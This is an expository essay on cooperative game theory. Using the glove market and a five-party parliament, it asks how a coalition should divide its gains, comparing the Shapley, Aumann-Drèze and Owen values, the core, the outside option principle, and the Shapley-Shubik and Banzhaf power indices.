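# Dividing a coalition's gains in proportion to bargaining power, and the case for counting outside options

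## The problem of dividing what a coalition earns

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies groups whose members can earn more together than apart, and how those members might split the proceeds. The members may be firms with a joint project or parties dividing ministries in a coalition government. One proposal is that shares should be in proportion to bargaining power, and that a member's power depends partly on the other groups it could have joined. A market with just three gloves shows why this is difficult.

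A owns a right glove, and B and C own one left glove each. A matched pair sells for one unit of money, and a single glove sells for nothing. A and B have sold their gloves as a pair, leaving C with an unsold left glove. How should A and B divide the money?

An equal split seems natural because neither A nor B could have earned anything alone. But A could have partnered with C instead, and B had no other possible partner, so perhaps A should get more. The question is then how much more.

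### Players, worths and unions

The glove market is an old teaching example. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used it as a model of trade in goods that are useful only in combination. Formally it is a coalition game: a set $N$ of players, and a function $v$ that assigns to every possible group $S$ of them a number $v(S)$, the group's worth. The worth is what the group can be sure of earning whatever everybody else does. The empty group has worth 0. Three players make eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and in the glove game only three of the eight are worth anything:

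$$v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,C\}) = v(\{A,B,C\}) = 1.$$

Writing a group's prospects as a single number assumes, as Shapley points out, that the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely to each other, as they can with money. The assumption is harmless when the players sell gloves for cash, but much less clearly so when they divide ministries.

A player's marginal contribution to a group is the value the player adds by joining it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. B contributes 1 to A alone, nothing to C alone, and nothing to A and C together, because they already have a pair. A null player contributes nothing to any group. Someone who brought only a hat to this market would be a null player. C receives nothing but is not a null player, because C would add 1 to A alone.

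A coalition structure divides all the players into the separate groups that have actually formed, as opposed to those that could have formed. Here the groups are {A, B} and {C}. Each group is called a union, even when it has only one member, like C. The standard treatment is *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), by the economists Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze. It requires each union to divide exactly its own worth among its members, with no payments between unions. Later writers call this local efficiency or component efficiency. In the glove game, C therefore gets 0 and the shares of A and B sum to 1, but any split between them meets this requirement.

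Aumann and Drèze ask the reader to picture the players going to business lunches in separate groups, each negotiating on the assumption that these groups will form. In the glove game, the players lose nothing by not all negotiating together, since C adds nothing to a pair that already exists. In other games, splitting up reduces the total earned, as in an example Aumann and Drèze owe to Michael Maschler. Three players earn nothing alone, any two earn 8, and all three earn 9. Two who happen to meet without the third will settle for 4 each and forgo the extra unit, because inviting the third would probably leave each player with 3. They would not even risk offering the third player half a unit, because once that player joins the talks, they have no guarantee that the bargaining will stop there.

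### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953, is the best-known measure of a player's position in a coalition game. If the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount it adds to what the group already inside can earn, a player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of entry.

For three players there are six orders, few enough to write out.

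| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A completes a pair in every order except the two in which A comes first. B and C each complete a pair only by arriving second, after A.

With more players the list of orders soon becomes unmanageable (ten players have more than three and a half million), and it is easier to group together all the orders in which the same set $S$ precedes player $i$. If $n$ is the number of players and $s$ the size of $S$, then

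$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can line up in $s!$ ways, and the players after $i$ can line up in $(n-s-1)!$ ways. For A, the groups {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6 and {B, C} has weight 1/3, which again gives 2/3.

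The random order is a device for calculating the shares, and traders need not actually arrive that way. An argument much more like haggling gives the same shares. Wiese (2010), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, has each player ask another, in effect, "where would you be without me?" The shares when all three deal together are $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$. If A walked out, B would be left with only C and would get 0, a loss of $x_B$. If B walked out, A and C would have one left glove and one right glove between them, and A would get 1/2, a loss of $x_A - 1/2$. If the two threats carry equal weight, then $x_B = x_A - 1/2$. By the same reasoning, $x_C = x_A - 1/2$. Since the three shares sum to 1, $x_A$ must be 2/3.

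The value can be defined in a third way, by its properties. Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the worth of all the players together satisfies the following four conditions.

- Efficiency: the shares sum to $v(N)$, the worth of everybody together.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a null player gets nothing.
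- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, a player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate ones.

(Shapley's own list was shorter. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* it has three entries, because a broader efficiency condition there covers null players as well.)

The four conditions are mild, but together they allow only one division, and the same reasoning later determines what happens to C. Consider first a game in which a group earns 1 if it includes every member of some fixed set of players, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition require the members of that set to split the 1 equally and the other players to get 0. The glove game can be built from games of this kind. Adding the game in which A and B are necessary to the game in which A and C are necessary gives every group the right worth except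 the group of all three, which earns 2 instead of 1. Subtracting the game in which all three are necessary corrects this. By additivity, A's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every coalition game can be broken up in this way, so the conditions fix the shares in every game. Additivity is the condition the proof relies on most, but it is much harder to accept as fair than the other three.

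The value is a sensible measure of position in a market. In Shapley's table of results, a lone right-glove owner has a value of 0.667 when there are two left-glove owners, 0.750 when there are three and 0.889 when there are eight. With two right gloves and three left ones, each right-glove owner has a value of 0.650 and each left-glove owner 0.233. Owners of the scarcer glove get more, but owners of the plentiful glove still get something, whereas under ordinary price competition their gloves would sell for nothing. Shapley thought they deserved some credit for what they could do by acting together. Two of the three left-glove owners could credibly threaten to withdraw from the market, which would make left gloves the scarce ones, although carrying out the threat would waste a pair.

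This still leaves open how A and B should divide their gain. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, so the figures 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 describe the three traders before anyone has paired up, when C still has a chance. Once A and B have paired up, they have 1 to divide, but their values sum to only 5/6. The missing 1/6 is C's value, which comes from the one order in which C joins A before B does.

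The Shapley values of a coalition's members can also add up to more than the coalition earns. Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues (2014), in *The proportional partitional Shapley value*, change the example so that one player holds two right gloves and the other two players hold a left glove each. All three together can now make two pairs, and their Shapley values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the first player teams up with just one of the others, the values of those two sum to 3/2, but they have only 1 to divide, so they cannot both receive their Shapley values.

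### Dividing inside the union

The obvious repair is to compute the Shapley value again with only the members of the union in the room. This is the Aumann-Drèze value. If $P(i)$ is the union to which player $i$ belongs, and $v|_{P(i)}$ is the original game cut down to the groups that its members can form among themselves, then player $i$ gets

$$\mathrm{AD}_i(v,P) = \varphi_i\bigl(v|_{P(i)}\bigr).$$

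A and B can arrive in two orders, and whoever arrives second completes the pair, so each gets 1/2. C gets 0 because it is alone in a union worth nothing.

Aumann and Drèze proved that C is irrelevant rather than assuming it. They began with the whole game, including C, and kept Shapley's conditions with two changes. Each union must distribute its own worth, and symmetry has to hold only for exchanges of players that leave every union's membership unchanged. They then proved that exactly one rule meets these conditions, and that it works inside each union separately.

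The pieces of the glove game show how this happens. In the piece where A and C are the necessary players, B is a null player and gets 0. The union {A, B} earns nothing in that piece, so A must also get 0. This step removes everything A could have made with C. The pair also gets nothing in the piece where all three players are necessary. In the remaining piece, A and B are the necessary players, and they split the gain equally. So anyone who wants C's presence to change the split must give up at least one of the conditions. Wiese drops the null-player condition, while Alonso-Meijide and colleagues keep it and drop additivity.

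The Aumann-Drèze value is easy to compute, and easy to defend to someone who thinks that only a coalition's own members matter. In Wiese's phrase, it treats every union as "an island". Abe (2026), in *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions*, explains the equal split in a larger market, with two left gloves and four right ones, by noting that the two members of a pair are in identical positions if the other four traders are disregarded. That is true, but it also means that A would get 1/2 however many spare left gloves the market held.

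In bigger unions, the Aumann-Drèze value can give the largest share to the owner of a glove that is plentiful in the wider market. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues consider a market with two right gloves and four left ones, where both right-glove owners form a union with one left-glove owner. Right gloves are scarce across the whole market, and the Shapley values are 11/15 for each right-glove owner and 2/15 for each left-glove owner. Inside the union, the left glove is scarce. The union can make one pair, and the Aumann-Drèze value gives 2/3 of the proceeds to the left-glove owner and 1/6 to each right-glove owner.

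Guillermo Owen interpreted coalition structures differently in 1977. He treated unions as blocs that bargain with one another over what all the players earn together, much as trade unions do, and only afterwards divide what each bloc has won. In the version where one player holds two right gloves, suppose that this player forms a bloc with one left-glove owner and the other stays outside. The Owen value first divides 2, the worth of all three players, into 3/2 for the bloc and 1/2 for the outsider. It then splits the bloc's 3/2 into 1 for the owner of the right gloves and 1/2 for the partner. Under the Aumann-Drèze value, the bloc has only the 1 it earns from its own pair of gloves, its two members get 1/2 each, and the outsider gets nothing. Both interpretations are valid, but they answer different questions. Owen's suits players who expect everyone to reach a deal in the end. The rest of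 the discussion concerns the case in which each union keeps what it earns and has to divide exactly that.

A and B may well decide that C should count for something. They then have to settle which alternatives to consider, including whether A really could have paired with C and whether that still matters now that the pair has been sold. They also need a measure of the power those alternatives confer. The Shapley value is one candidate, but there are others, and they can give different results, especially in voting bodies. A measure of power still doesn't determine the shares. Suppose both accept 2/3 as a fair measure of A's power and 1/6 as a fair measure of B's. If they scale these figures up proportionally to sum to 1, A gets 4/5 and B gets 1/5. If each instead takes its own figure plus half of the missing 1/6, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4.

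## Whether and when outside options should count

A can argue for more than half of the money because A could have replaced B with C, but B could not have replaced A. An equal split does not reflect that difference. In a 2013 lecture for Wiese's course at Leipzig, André Casajus and Martin Kohl make the same argument for the owners of scarce gloves in a larger market.

B can answer that C put nothing into the pair that A and B sold. C's glove changes what each of them would have lost if the other had walked away before the sale, but not what they produce together. A would have lost nothing, provided C asked for no more than B did, while B would have lost everything. So A and B disagree about whether shares should depend only on what they produced together or also on how badly each needed the other.

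The Leipzig lecture quotes two older passages that support A's side. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern wrote that the other alliances open to each ally decisively influence how the allies divide their proceeds. Although those other alliances never form, their "virtual" existence helps to shape the one that does. In 1992, Maschler described a later stage, when the coalitions have "crystallized" and their members have stopped listening to outsiders but still have to settle the final shares. He thought that outside options might affect those shares even then, when members were unlikely to defect.

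Both passages are predictions about how people will divide the money, and neither implies that A ought to get more. *Outside options, component efficiency, and stability* (Casajus, 2009) does start from a claim about what ought to happen, namely that splitting a coalition should affect the players who stay together in the same way. Suppose that A, B and C agree on shares as a group of three and C then leaves. B should then gain or lose as much as A does, so A keeps any lead over B from the three-way agreement. This principle about how to treat people could be right even if real traders always split their money equally, and an accurate prediction would not show that it is right. A mediator who accepts only the prediction can tell B what division to expect, but has no grounds for telling B that it is fair.

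The difference matters here because A and B have already sold their pair, so A can no longer take the right glove to C. If the money is now in an account that neither can open without the other, a quarrel hurts them both equally, and it is hard to see why mentioning C should sway B at all. Before the sale, A could have asked both left-glove owners for their terms. Had A known that the money would be split equally regardless, A would have had good reason to fix the shares beforehand, and B, competing with C, would have had good reason to agree. The best argument for still counting C after the sale is that A and B would probably have counted C in any agreement they made before it. This argument fails if A never had that choice, for instance because C's glove was the wrong size or A could not have reached C in time.

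### The core, where A takes everything

If C counts as an outside option, it is not obvious where A's demands should stop. Suppose A and B have provisionally agreed on 3/4 and 1/4. A can then offer C 1/8. C accepts, since C would otherwise get nothing, and A now has 7/8. B can win A back only by accepting less than 1/8, and C can then accept even less. The bidding ends when A gets the left glove for nothing.

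The core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by leaving to work on its own. Suppose A and B are in one union and C is in another. Local efficiency then gives C nothing, and A's and B's shares add up to 1. A and C could earn 1 together, so they would leave unless their shares also added up to at least 1. Since C gets 0, A must get 1, so the only division in the core leaves B with nothing.

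The same holds in any market where one kind of glove is scarcer than the other. At least one owner of the plentiful kind has no partner and gets 0. Any owner of the scarce kind could pair with that person and earn 1, so each must get 1. This is true even with 1,000 right gloves and 1,001 left gloves. Without the spare left glove, the core contains every division in which all the right-glove owners get the same amount, from 0 to 1, and their partners get the rest.

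This may be about right as a forecast for a market with open and fierce bidding, but it is an obviously flawed way for A and B to divide their money, because without a left glove they would have had nothing to sell. Casajus and Kohl's lecture for Wiese's course presents the equal split and the core as opposite mistakes. The equal split recognises that B's glove was necessary but ignores A's alternatives, and the core does the reverse. For a market with two scarce gloves and four plentiful ones, where two pairs have formed, the lecture lists 0.50 for the owner of a scarce glove under the Aumann-Drèze value and 1 under the core. Two rules that Wiese and Casajus designed to count outside options give 0.72 and 0.80. Falling between two bad extremes doesn't make a rule right, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.80 suggests that the case for counting alternatives doesn't settle how much weight they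 should get.

Counting outside options at all also has the awkward consequence that a null player may have to pay its partner. Suppose A forms a union with the owner of the hat, a null player. A adds at least as much as the hat owner to every group and more to some, so any rule that rewards outside options should give A more. But the union earns 0, so A can get more only if the hat owner pays A. Casajus and Kohl accept this, replying that the union would never form because the hat owner would do better alone. That defence is fair when people choose their partners freely, but much weaker if somebody else put A and the hat owner together.

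### Leaving, stalling and threatening

People often use "outside option" for anything that happens if talks fail. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of models that specify who makes which offer when, separates three cases: a player leaves to take the best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks go on forever without agreement. Only the first involves an outside option. The disagreement point is what the players get in the other two cases, either after the talks have collapsed or while they are stalled.

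In a strike, the disagreement point is the income the workers and the firm each have while nobody is working. A job a striker could take at another firm is an outside option. In the glove market, the disagreement point is 0 for both A and B, since neither earns anything while they argue. A's outside option is whatever deal A could make with C.

The disagreement point has a well-established place in the theory. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over it. If they are dividing 100 in money and care only about how much they get, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their disagreement payoffs, the first player's share under this Nash bargaining solution is

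$$x_1 = d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - d_1 - d_2).$$

Each player takes their disagreement payoff and half of what is left. The formula is simple enough that economists modelling wage talks commonly substitute the value of leaving for $d_1$ and $d_2$, as the survey notes. Whether they may do so depends on why the bargainers want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studied two reasons, impatience and the fear that negotiations will break down. When either pressure is very slight, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. According to the survey, the disagreement point is endless stalemate if impatience drives the players and the payoffs after a breakdown if fear of a breakdown drives them, so it is not the value of leaving in either case.

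A threat to do harm is different again. If A says "I'll sell to C instead", B can believe it whenever C's terms are better than B's. If A says "I'll cut up my glove unless you take a tenth", A would gain nothing by doing it, and B has every reason to call the bluff. Nash (1953) did analyse threats of this second kind. In his threat game both players first bind themselves to some course of action in case the talks fail, the two threats together fix the disagreement point, and only then do they bargain. The survey by Binmore and colleagues warns that the results mean something only where players really can bind themselves, and follows the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that they often can. Someone dividing A's and B's money can therefore give A credit for C without giving A credit for a pair of scissors. (The joint withdrawal of left gloves that Shapley had in mind falls somewhere in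 between, since the owners would waste a pair by carrying it out and might still come out ahead.)

### The outside option principle

A's argument faces a serious objection once one separates leaving from stalling. Suppose two people have 100 to divide. The first could leave at any time and collect 30 elsewhere, and the second has no alternative. They settle on 50 each, as they would have done without the 30, because a person who expects to get 50 by staying will not leave for 30. The first may argue that the 30 is safe in any case and only the other 70 should be split equally, which would give 65 and 35. But the second knows that the first won't leave, and so has no reason to accept 35.

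If the first person's outside option is instead worth 60, they would leave rather than accept 50. To prevent that, the second person has to offer 60, which leaves 40 for themselves, and has no reason to offer more.

| First person's outside option | Splitting the gain over the option | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 |
| 30 | 65 : 35 | 50 : 50 |
| 60 | 80 : 20 | 60 : 40 |

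Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option sets a lower bound on what its owner gets. It has no effect on the division if its owner would get at least that much anyway. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) describes the principle this way and traces it to the 1986 article by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky.

The principle follows from a model of haggling that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two people take turns to propose a division, and each refusal delays the deal and reduces its value by, say, 1 per cent. If the proposer keeps $x$ of each unit, the other person accepts as long as $1-x$ is at least $0.99x$, the value of refusing and becoming the proposer one round later. Setting the two equal gives $x = 1/1.99$, so the proposer gets about 50.25 out of 100 and the other about 49.75. If the person who has just refused an offer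 can leave and collect 30, staying is still better, since it is worth 49.75, so nobody leaves and the offers don't change. If that person can collect 60, leaving is better, and the proposer has to offer 60 to prevent it.

The result depends more on the details of the talks than the simple story suggests. In this model nobody can leave without first hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a variant by Avner Shaked in which players can leave right after the other side rejects their offer, as a dealer on the telephone might. A player can then warn that an offer is the last one. The warning works in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer singles out one division. Binmore and colleagues regard the version with a last chance as the right one for traditional face-to-face bargaining, though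 they find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle in the laboratory by comparing two predictions. The first took the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's solution, as in the middle column of the table. The second, derived from the best strategies in a bargaining game, made the option irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere, as in the right-hand column. The second prediction performed well by comparison. Both rules predict the same split when the option is worth nothing, so only cases like the 30 and the 60 can test them. Something similar seems to hold outside the laboratory. Talamàs cites a finding by Simon Jäger and colleagues (2018) that wages hardly responded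 to sharp increases in unemployment benefits. Few people with a job would leave it to live on benefits, so on this principle better benefits should not raise their wages.

Kahn and Murnighan's later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied the outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour generally shifted in the predicted direction, but not by the predicted amounts.

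An experiment by Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick (1994) is even more awkward for the principle, because the option in it was worth nothing. Zwick and Mak describe it in *Gaming with Fairness*, a review of bargaining experiments. Pairs divided $20, and each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In theory, the low-cost player gets nearly everything. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing except the costs they had already run up. No sensible player would use such an option, so it should have made no difference. But by the third time of playing, in games where the low-cost player moved first, that player got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of the games without the quit option and in none of the games with it. Although high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, the option changed the outcome, acting more like a threat of harm than an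 alternative to a deal.

So the principle is a decent first approximation for someone with a fixed sum waiting elsewhere, though people depart from it in ways that theory doesn't yet fully explain. It still weakens Maschler's remark about late bargaining, because if nobody is likely to defect, the options that would tempt them to defect are mostly ones we should ignore under the principle. It does less to weaken the claim that shares *should* reflect alternatives. Binmore and colleagues say explicitly in their survey that the theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. An arbitrator who thinks that a person with 30 in hand deserves more than a person with nothing can keep that view after learning that the two would have settled at 50 each.

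### When the outside option is itself up for negotiation

The 30 and the 60 are sums that someone can collect without bargaining. A has no such sum, because if A leaves B, A has to bargain with C over how to split the 1 that they can earn together. The value of leaving therefore depends on what C will accept.

In an example from Talamàs, an employer and a graduate can produce 1 together, and the employer could instead hire an equally good graduate at some wage $w'$. By the outside option principle, the first graduate gets 1/2, or $w'$ if that is lower. Let A be the employer, B the first graduate and C the rival. If C would accept a tenth, B gets a tenth. If C would hold out for half, B gets half and C makes no difference. If C would accept almost nothing, B also gets almost nothing, as in the core. The principle therefore allows every division from the equal split to the core, depending on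 $w'$, which it takes as given.

What C will accept also depends on what B will accept, since each will accept little if the other is about to. Talamàs illustrates the danger of this circularity with business graduates who tell Wall Street that Main Street pays them $w$, and tell Main Street that Wall Street does. If each firm pays $w$ because the other does, any wage can seem justified.

One way to avoid the circularity is to specify how the talks proceed. The survey by Binmore and colleagues reports four sets of rules for talks between a seller with a single good and two possible buyers. When both buyers value the good at 1, this is the glove game, with the seller as A.

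- In an auction, the seller names a price that both buyers hear, and if both refuse it they make counter-offers at the same moment. The good sells for 1, so A takes everything, as in the core.
- On the telephone, the seller talks to one buyer at a time and can hang up and call the other when it is the seller's turn to make an offer. The price is about half of what the good is worth to the buyer, as if the other buyer did not exist.
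- Under random matching, chance pairs the seller with one of the buyers in each period and picks which of them makes an offer. If the periods are short, the price is again close to 1.
- In a fourth model, by Faruk Gul, pairs of players meet at random and one can rent the other's right to take part in the market. If strategies depend only on who holds which rights, each player's expected income is close to its Shapley value, here 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

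The telephone and random-matching models are similar but lead to very different prices. In the telephone model, a seller who hangs up on one buyer has to start again with another who will haggle exactly as the first did, so switching gains the seller nothing. Under random matching, a buyer who refuses a high price may lose the good permanently, because the seller may be paired with the rival buyer in the next period. The seller runs no such risk, because there is always a buyer to meet. A third party therefore helps one bargainer only if its presence makes it risky for the other to hold out.

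Suppose the two buyers in the auction value the good differently, the keener one at $v$ and the other at 1. If $v$ is 1.6, the seller and the keener buyer would agree on about 0.8 on their own, but the second buyer would pay up to 1, so the price is about 1. If $v$ is 3, the seller and the keener buyer agree on about 1.5, and the second buyer has no effect on the price. This is the outside option principle again, except that here the bidding determines the option's value.

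Talamàs breaks the circle differently, for markets in which new people keep arriving. In each period one person may propose a partnership and a division, and everyone faces a small risk of having to leave the market before finding a partner. When this risk is tiny and everyone is equally likely to propose, each person's equilibrium share is the most they could get from an equal split with a partner who would also get at least their own equilibrium share. Nobody can justify a high share in one partnership by pointing to a high share in another unless the second share can be justified independently.

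In his restaurant example, a chef and a maître d' can earn 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître d' 60, and a cook and a manager 50. Chefs and maîtres d' can't do better than half of 100, so they pair up and take 50 each. A chef who split 80 equally with a manager would get only 40, so the chef gets the 50 available elsewhere and the manager gets 30. A manager who can get 30 from a chef won't accept 25, half of what a manager and a cook earn together, so the cook gets 20.

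Outside options matter a great deal in this market, but only in one direction. The chef's possible deal with the maître d' lowers the manager's payoff by 10, while the chef's possible deal with the manager has no effect on the maître d'. A small rise in what cooks and managers can earn together goes entirely to the cooks, because what managers can get from chefs has already fixed the managers' share. Any rule that gives every player some credit for every alternative would not reproduce this pattern.

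One can also apply Talamàs's model to the glove market. He allows for scarcity by making each owner of a plentiful good less likely to propose. With one right-glove owner and two left-glove owners in the market at any time, and each side equally likely to propose, A proposes twice as often as B. In the limit they divide the money in the same ratio, 2/3 to 1/3. The outside-option rule in Wiese's slides happens to give the same shares. With two scarce gloves and four plentiful ones, the model still gives 2/3, while Wiese's rule gives the 0.72 mentioned above. The model assumes that another right glove will turn up for C before long. In the original market C is shut out for good, which should make B more anxious to settle than the model allows.

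A's need to negotiate with C therefore answers only part of the objection. Nobody can dismiss C by saying that A's option is worth 30 and A was going to get 50 anyway, because the option's value depends on what A and C would agree. But it doesn't follow that C must count, since the seller on the telephone gets no benefit from the second buyer, and the chef and the maître d' divide their 100 as if they were alone in the city. If A wants C to affect the split, A should be able to show that B risked losing the deal to C by holding out, for example because both left-glove owners heard A's terms and either could have accepted them first. If A had already settled on B and would have called C only after a quarrel, B has a good case for half.

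## Measuring each player's bargaining power

In the glove market, the Shapley value can measure how good each trader's alternatives are. A party's seat count, the obvious measure of bargaining power in a parliament, can be badly misleading.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues give the example of a 270-seat parliament in which five parties hold 130, 50, 50, 30 and 10 seats and a government needs 136. The largest party can reach 136 with any one of the others, even the party with 10. The other four hold 140 seats together, so they can govern without the largest party only if all four join. There are therefore five minimal winning coalitions, meaning those that would lose their majority if any one member left. Four of them pair the largest party with one smaller party, and the fifth consists of all four smaller parties.

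A 50-seat party has five times as many seats as the 10-seat party, but it can't do anything more with them. Swapping one for the other in any group doesn't change whether the group wins. When the largest party looks for a partner, the 10-seat party is as useful as any other.

This is a voting game, a coalition game in which a group is worth 1 if it can win and 0 if it can't, and adding members never turns a winning group into a losing one. The glove game is also a voting game, since any group of the three traders either has a pair or doesn't. Game theorists call the five-party version an apex game, because the one big player needs only one ally to win and the small players can beat it only if they all unite.

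Vote shares have been a misleading measure of power in real institutions too. Under the rule that the European Community's Council of Ministers used from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with 12 needed to pass a measure. Every member but Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so the other five could never contribute exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Luxembourg's vote therefore never made any difference, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*, so the country was a null player despite having a seventeenth of the votes.

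### Counting orders and counting groups

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied the Shapley value to voting games, including the United States Congress. If the parties join a group one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from a losing group into a winning one. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it does so.

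The largest party is equally likely to arrive in any of the five positions. If it comes first, it has no ally yet, and if it comes last, the other four have already won. In second, third or fourth place it completes a majority. Its index is therefore 3/5. A smaller party completes a majority if it arrives second, straight after the largest party, or fourth, with only the largest party still to come. Each of these has a probability of 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, so its index is 1/10. The five figures are

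$$\tfrac{1}{10}(6,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,1).$$

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a different count in 1965, when American courts were working out what "one person, one vote" required of legislatures. He counted the losing groups that a voter could turn into winning ones by joining, regardless of the order in which members joined. Later writers call these the voter's swings.

The other four parties can form 16 groups, counting the empty one. The largest party turns a group into a winner if it contains one, two or three parties, and there are 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 such groups. A smaller party has only two swings, when it joins the largest party alone and when it joins the other three small parties. The counts are 14, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which sum to 22, so the Banzhaf index is

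$$\tfrac{1}{11}(7,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,1).$$

The results differ because the two methods weight groups differently. When parties arrive in random order, the largest is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others, and it can swing the result in three of those five cases. Banzhaf's method gives every group the same weight, and most groups are of middling size, so the largest party can swing 14 of the 16. Banzhaf's method doesn't always give the strong player more than Shapley's does. In the glove game, A has three swings and B and C have one each, so the Banzhaf index gives A 3/5, less than its Shapley value of 2/3. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, found more striking differences in bodies with very many small voters.

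| Game | Player | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 130-seat party | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| Parliament | each smaller party | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| Gloves | A | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Gloves | B or C | 0.167 | 0.200 |

Neither method describes very well how coalitions arise. Banzhaf first said that he assumed nothing about which combinations of votes were likely. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) object in *Voting Power Measurement* that he then had no reason to count each combination once. A year later Banzhaf argued that all combinations were equally possible *a priori*, that is, before anyone knows what the voters want. That amounts to assuming that every voter tosses a coin. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had used the same assumption in 1946. He reasoned that a voter with no power is on the winning side half the time, and a powerful voter is on it more often. In its later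 form, his measure is $2r - 1$, where $r$ is the probability of being on the winning side. This equals the probability that the voter's own vote decides the result, which is 14/16 for the largest party and 2/16 for each of the others.

Shapley and Shubik called the random orders in which politicians queue up "just a convenient conceptual device" (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover's *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, 2000). The case for their index therefore rests on Shapley's conditions, but one of these, additivity, causes a technical problem in voting games. If a group wins in both of two voting games, its worth in their sum is 2, so the sum is not a voting game and additivity does not apply. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover reject Shapley and Shubik's claim that any other scheme for assigning power leads to logical inconsistency.

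In 1975 Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof with a substitute called the transfer condition. One can combine any two voting rules into a lenient rule, under which a group wins if it wins under either of them, and a strict rule, under which it must win under both. The transfer condition requires a voter's power under the lenient and strict rules to add up to the same total as its power under the original two. Felsenthal and Machover don't find this compelling, and it is hard to say why a politician should care about it. But it helps locate the disagreement, because Penrose's unscaled measure satisfies the transfer condition, symmetry and the null-player condition, and fails only efficiency. In the five-party parliament, its values sum to 11/8. So the choice between the two ways of counting depends on whether there is a fixed total to share out.

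### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two meanings of voting power. I-power is a voter's influence, meaning the chance of affecting whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves.

The Banzhaf index measures a party's influence over the outcome of a vote, while the Shapley-Shubik index was designed to measure the share of a prize it can expect. The Banzhaf index suits a parliamentary vote on, for example, a smoking ban. Everyone will live under the ban if it passes, including those who voted against it, and a party can vote on the merits without making a deal with anyone, so a secret ballot would do no harm. The Shapley-Shubik index suits a vote to choose a government, where the winners share out the ministries. Only the winners get any, and they have to agree on the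 division beforehand. With a secret ballot, nobody could check who had kept to the agreement.

The sociologist James Coleman criticised the Shapley-Shubik index in 1971, arguing that most collective decisions resemble the smoking ban, in that supporters of a law can't divide its consequences among themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as an American party convention, where the winning candidate can hand out favours to the delegations that backed him. Ministries and the money from a pair of gloves can also be divided, so Coleman's criticism barely applies here.

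The distinction counts against using Banzhaf figures as shares. Felsenthal and Machover give an example of a committee with three voters who must all agree and a fourth member who has no vote. Each voter decides the result when the other two vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time if they vote by coin toss. If the fourth member then gets a vote and three yes votes are still enough, each of the original three decides the result when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens 3/8 of the time. Their influence has grown, but their Banzhaf index has dropped from 1/3 to 1/4 because total influence has also grown and the fourth member now has part of it. If the figures were shares of a fixed prize, the same drop would be a loss.

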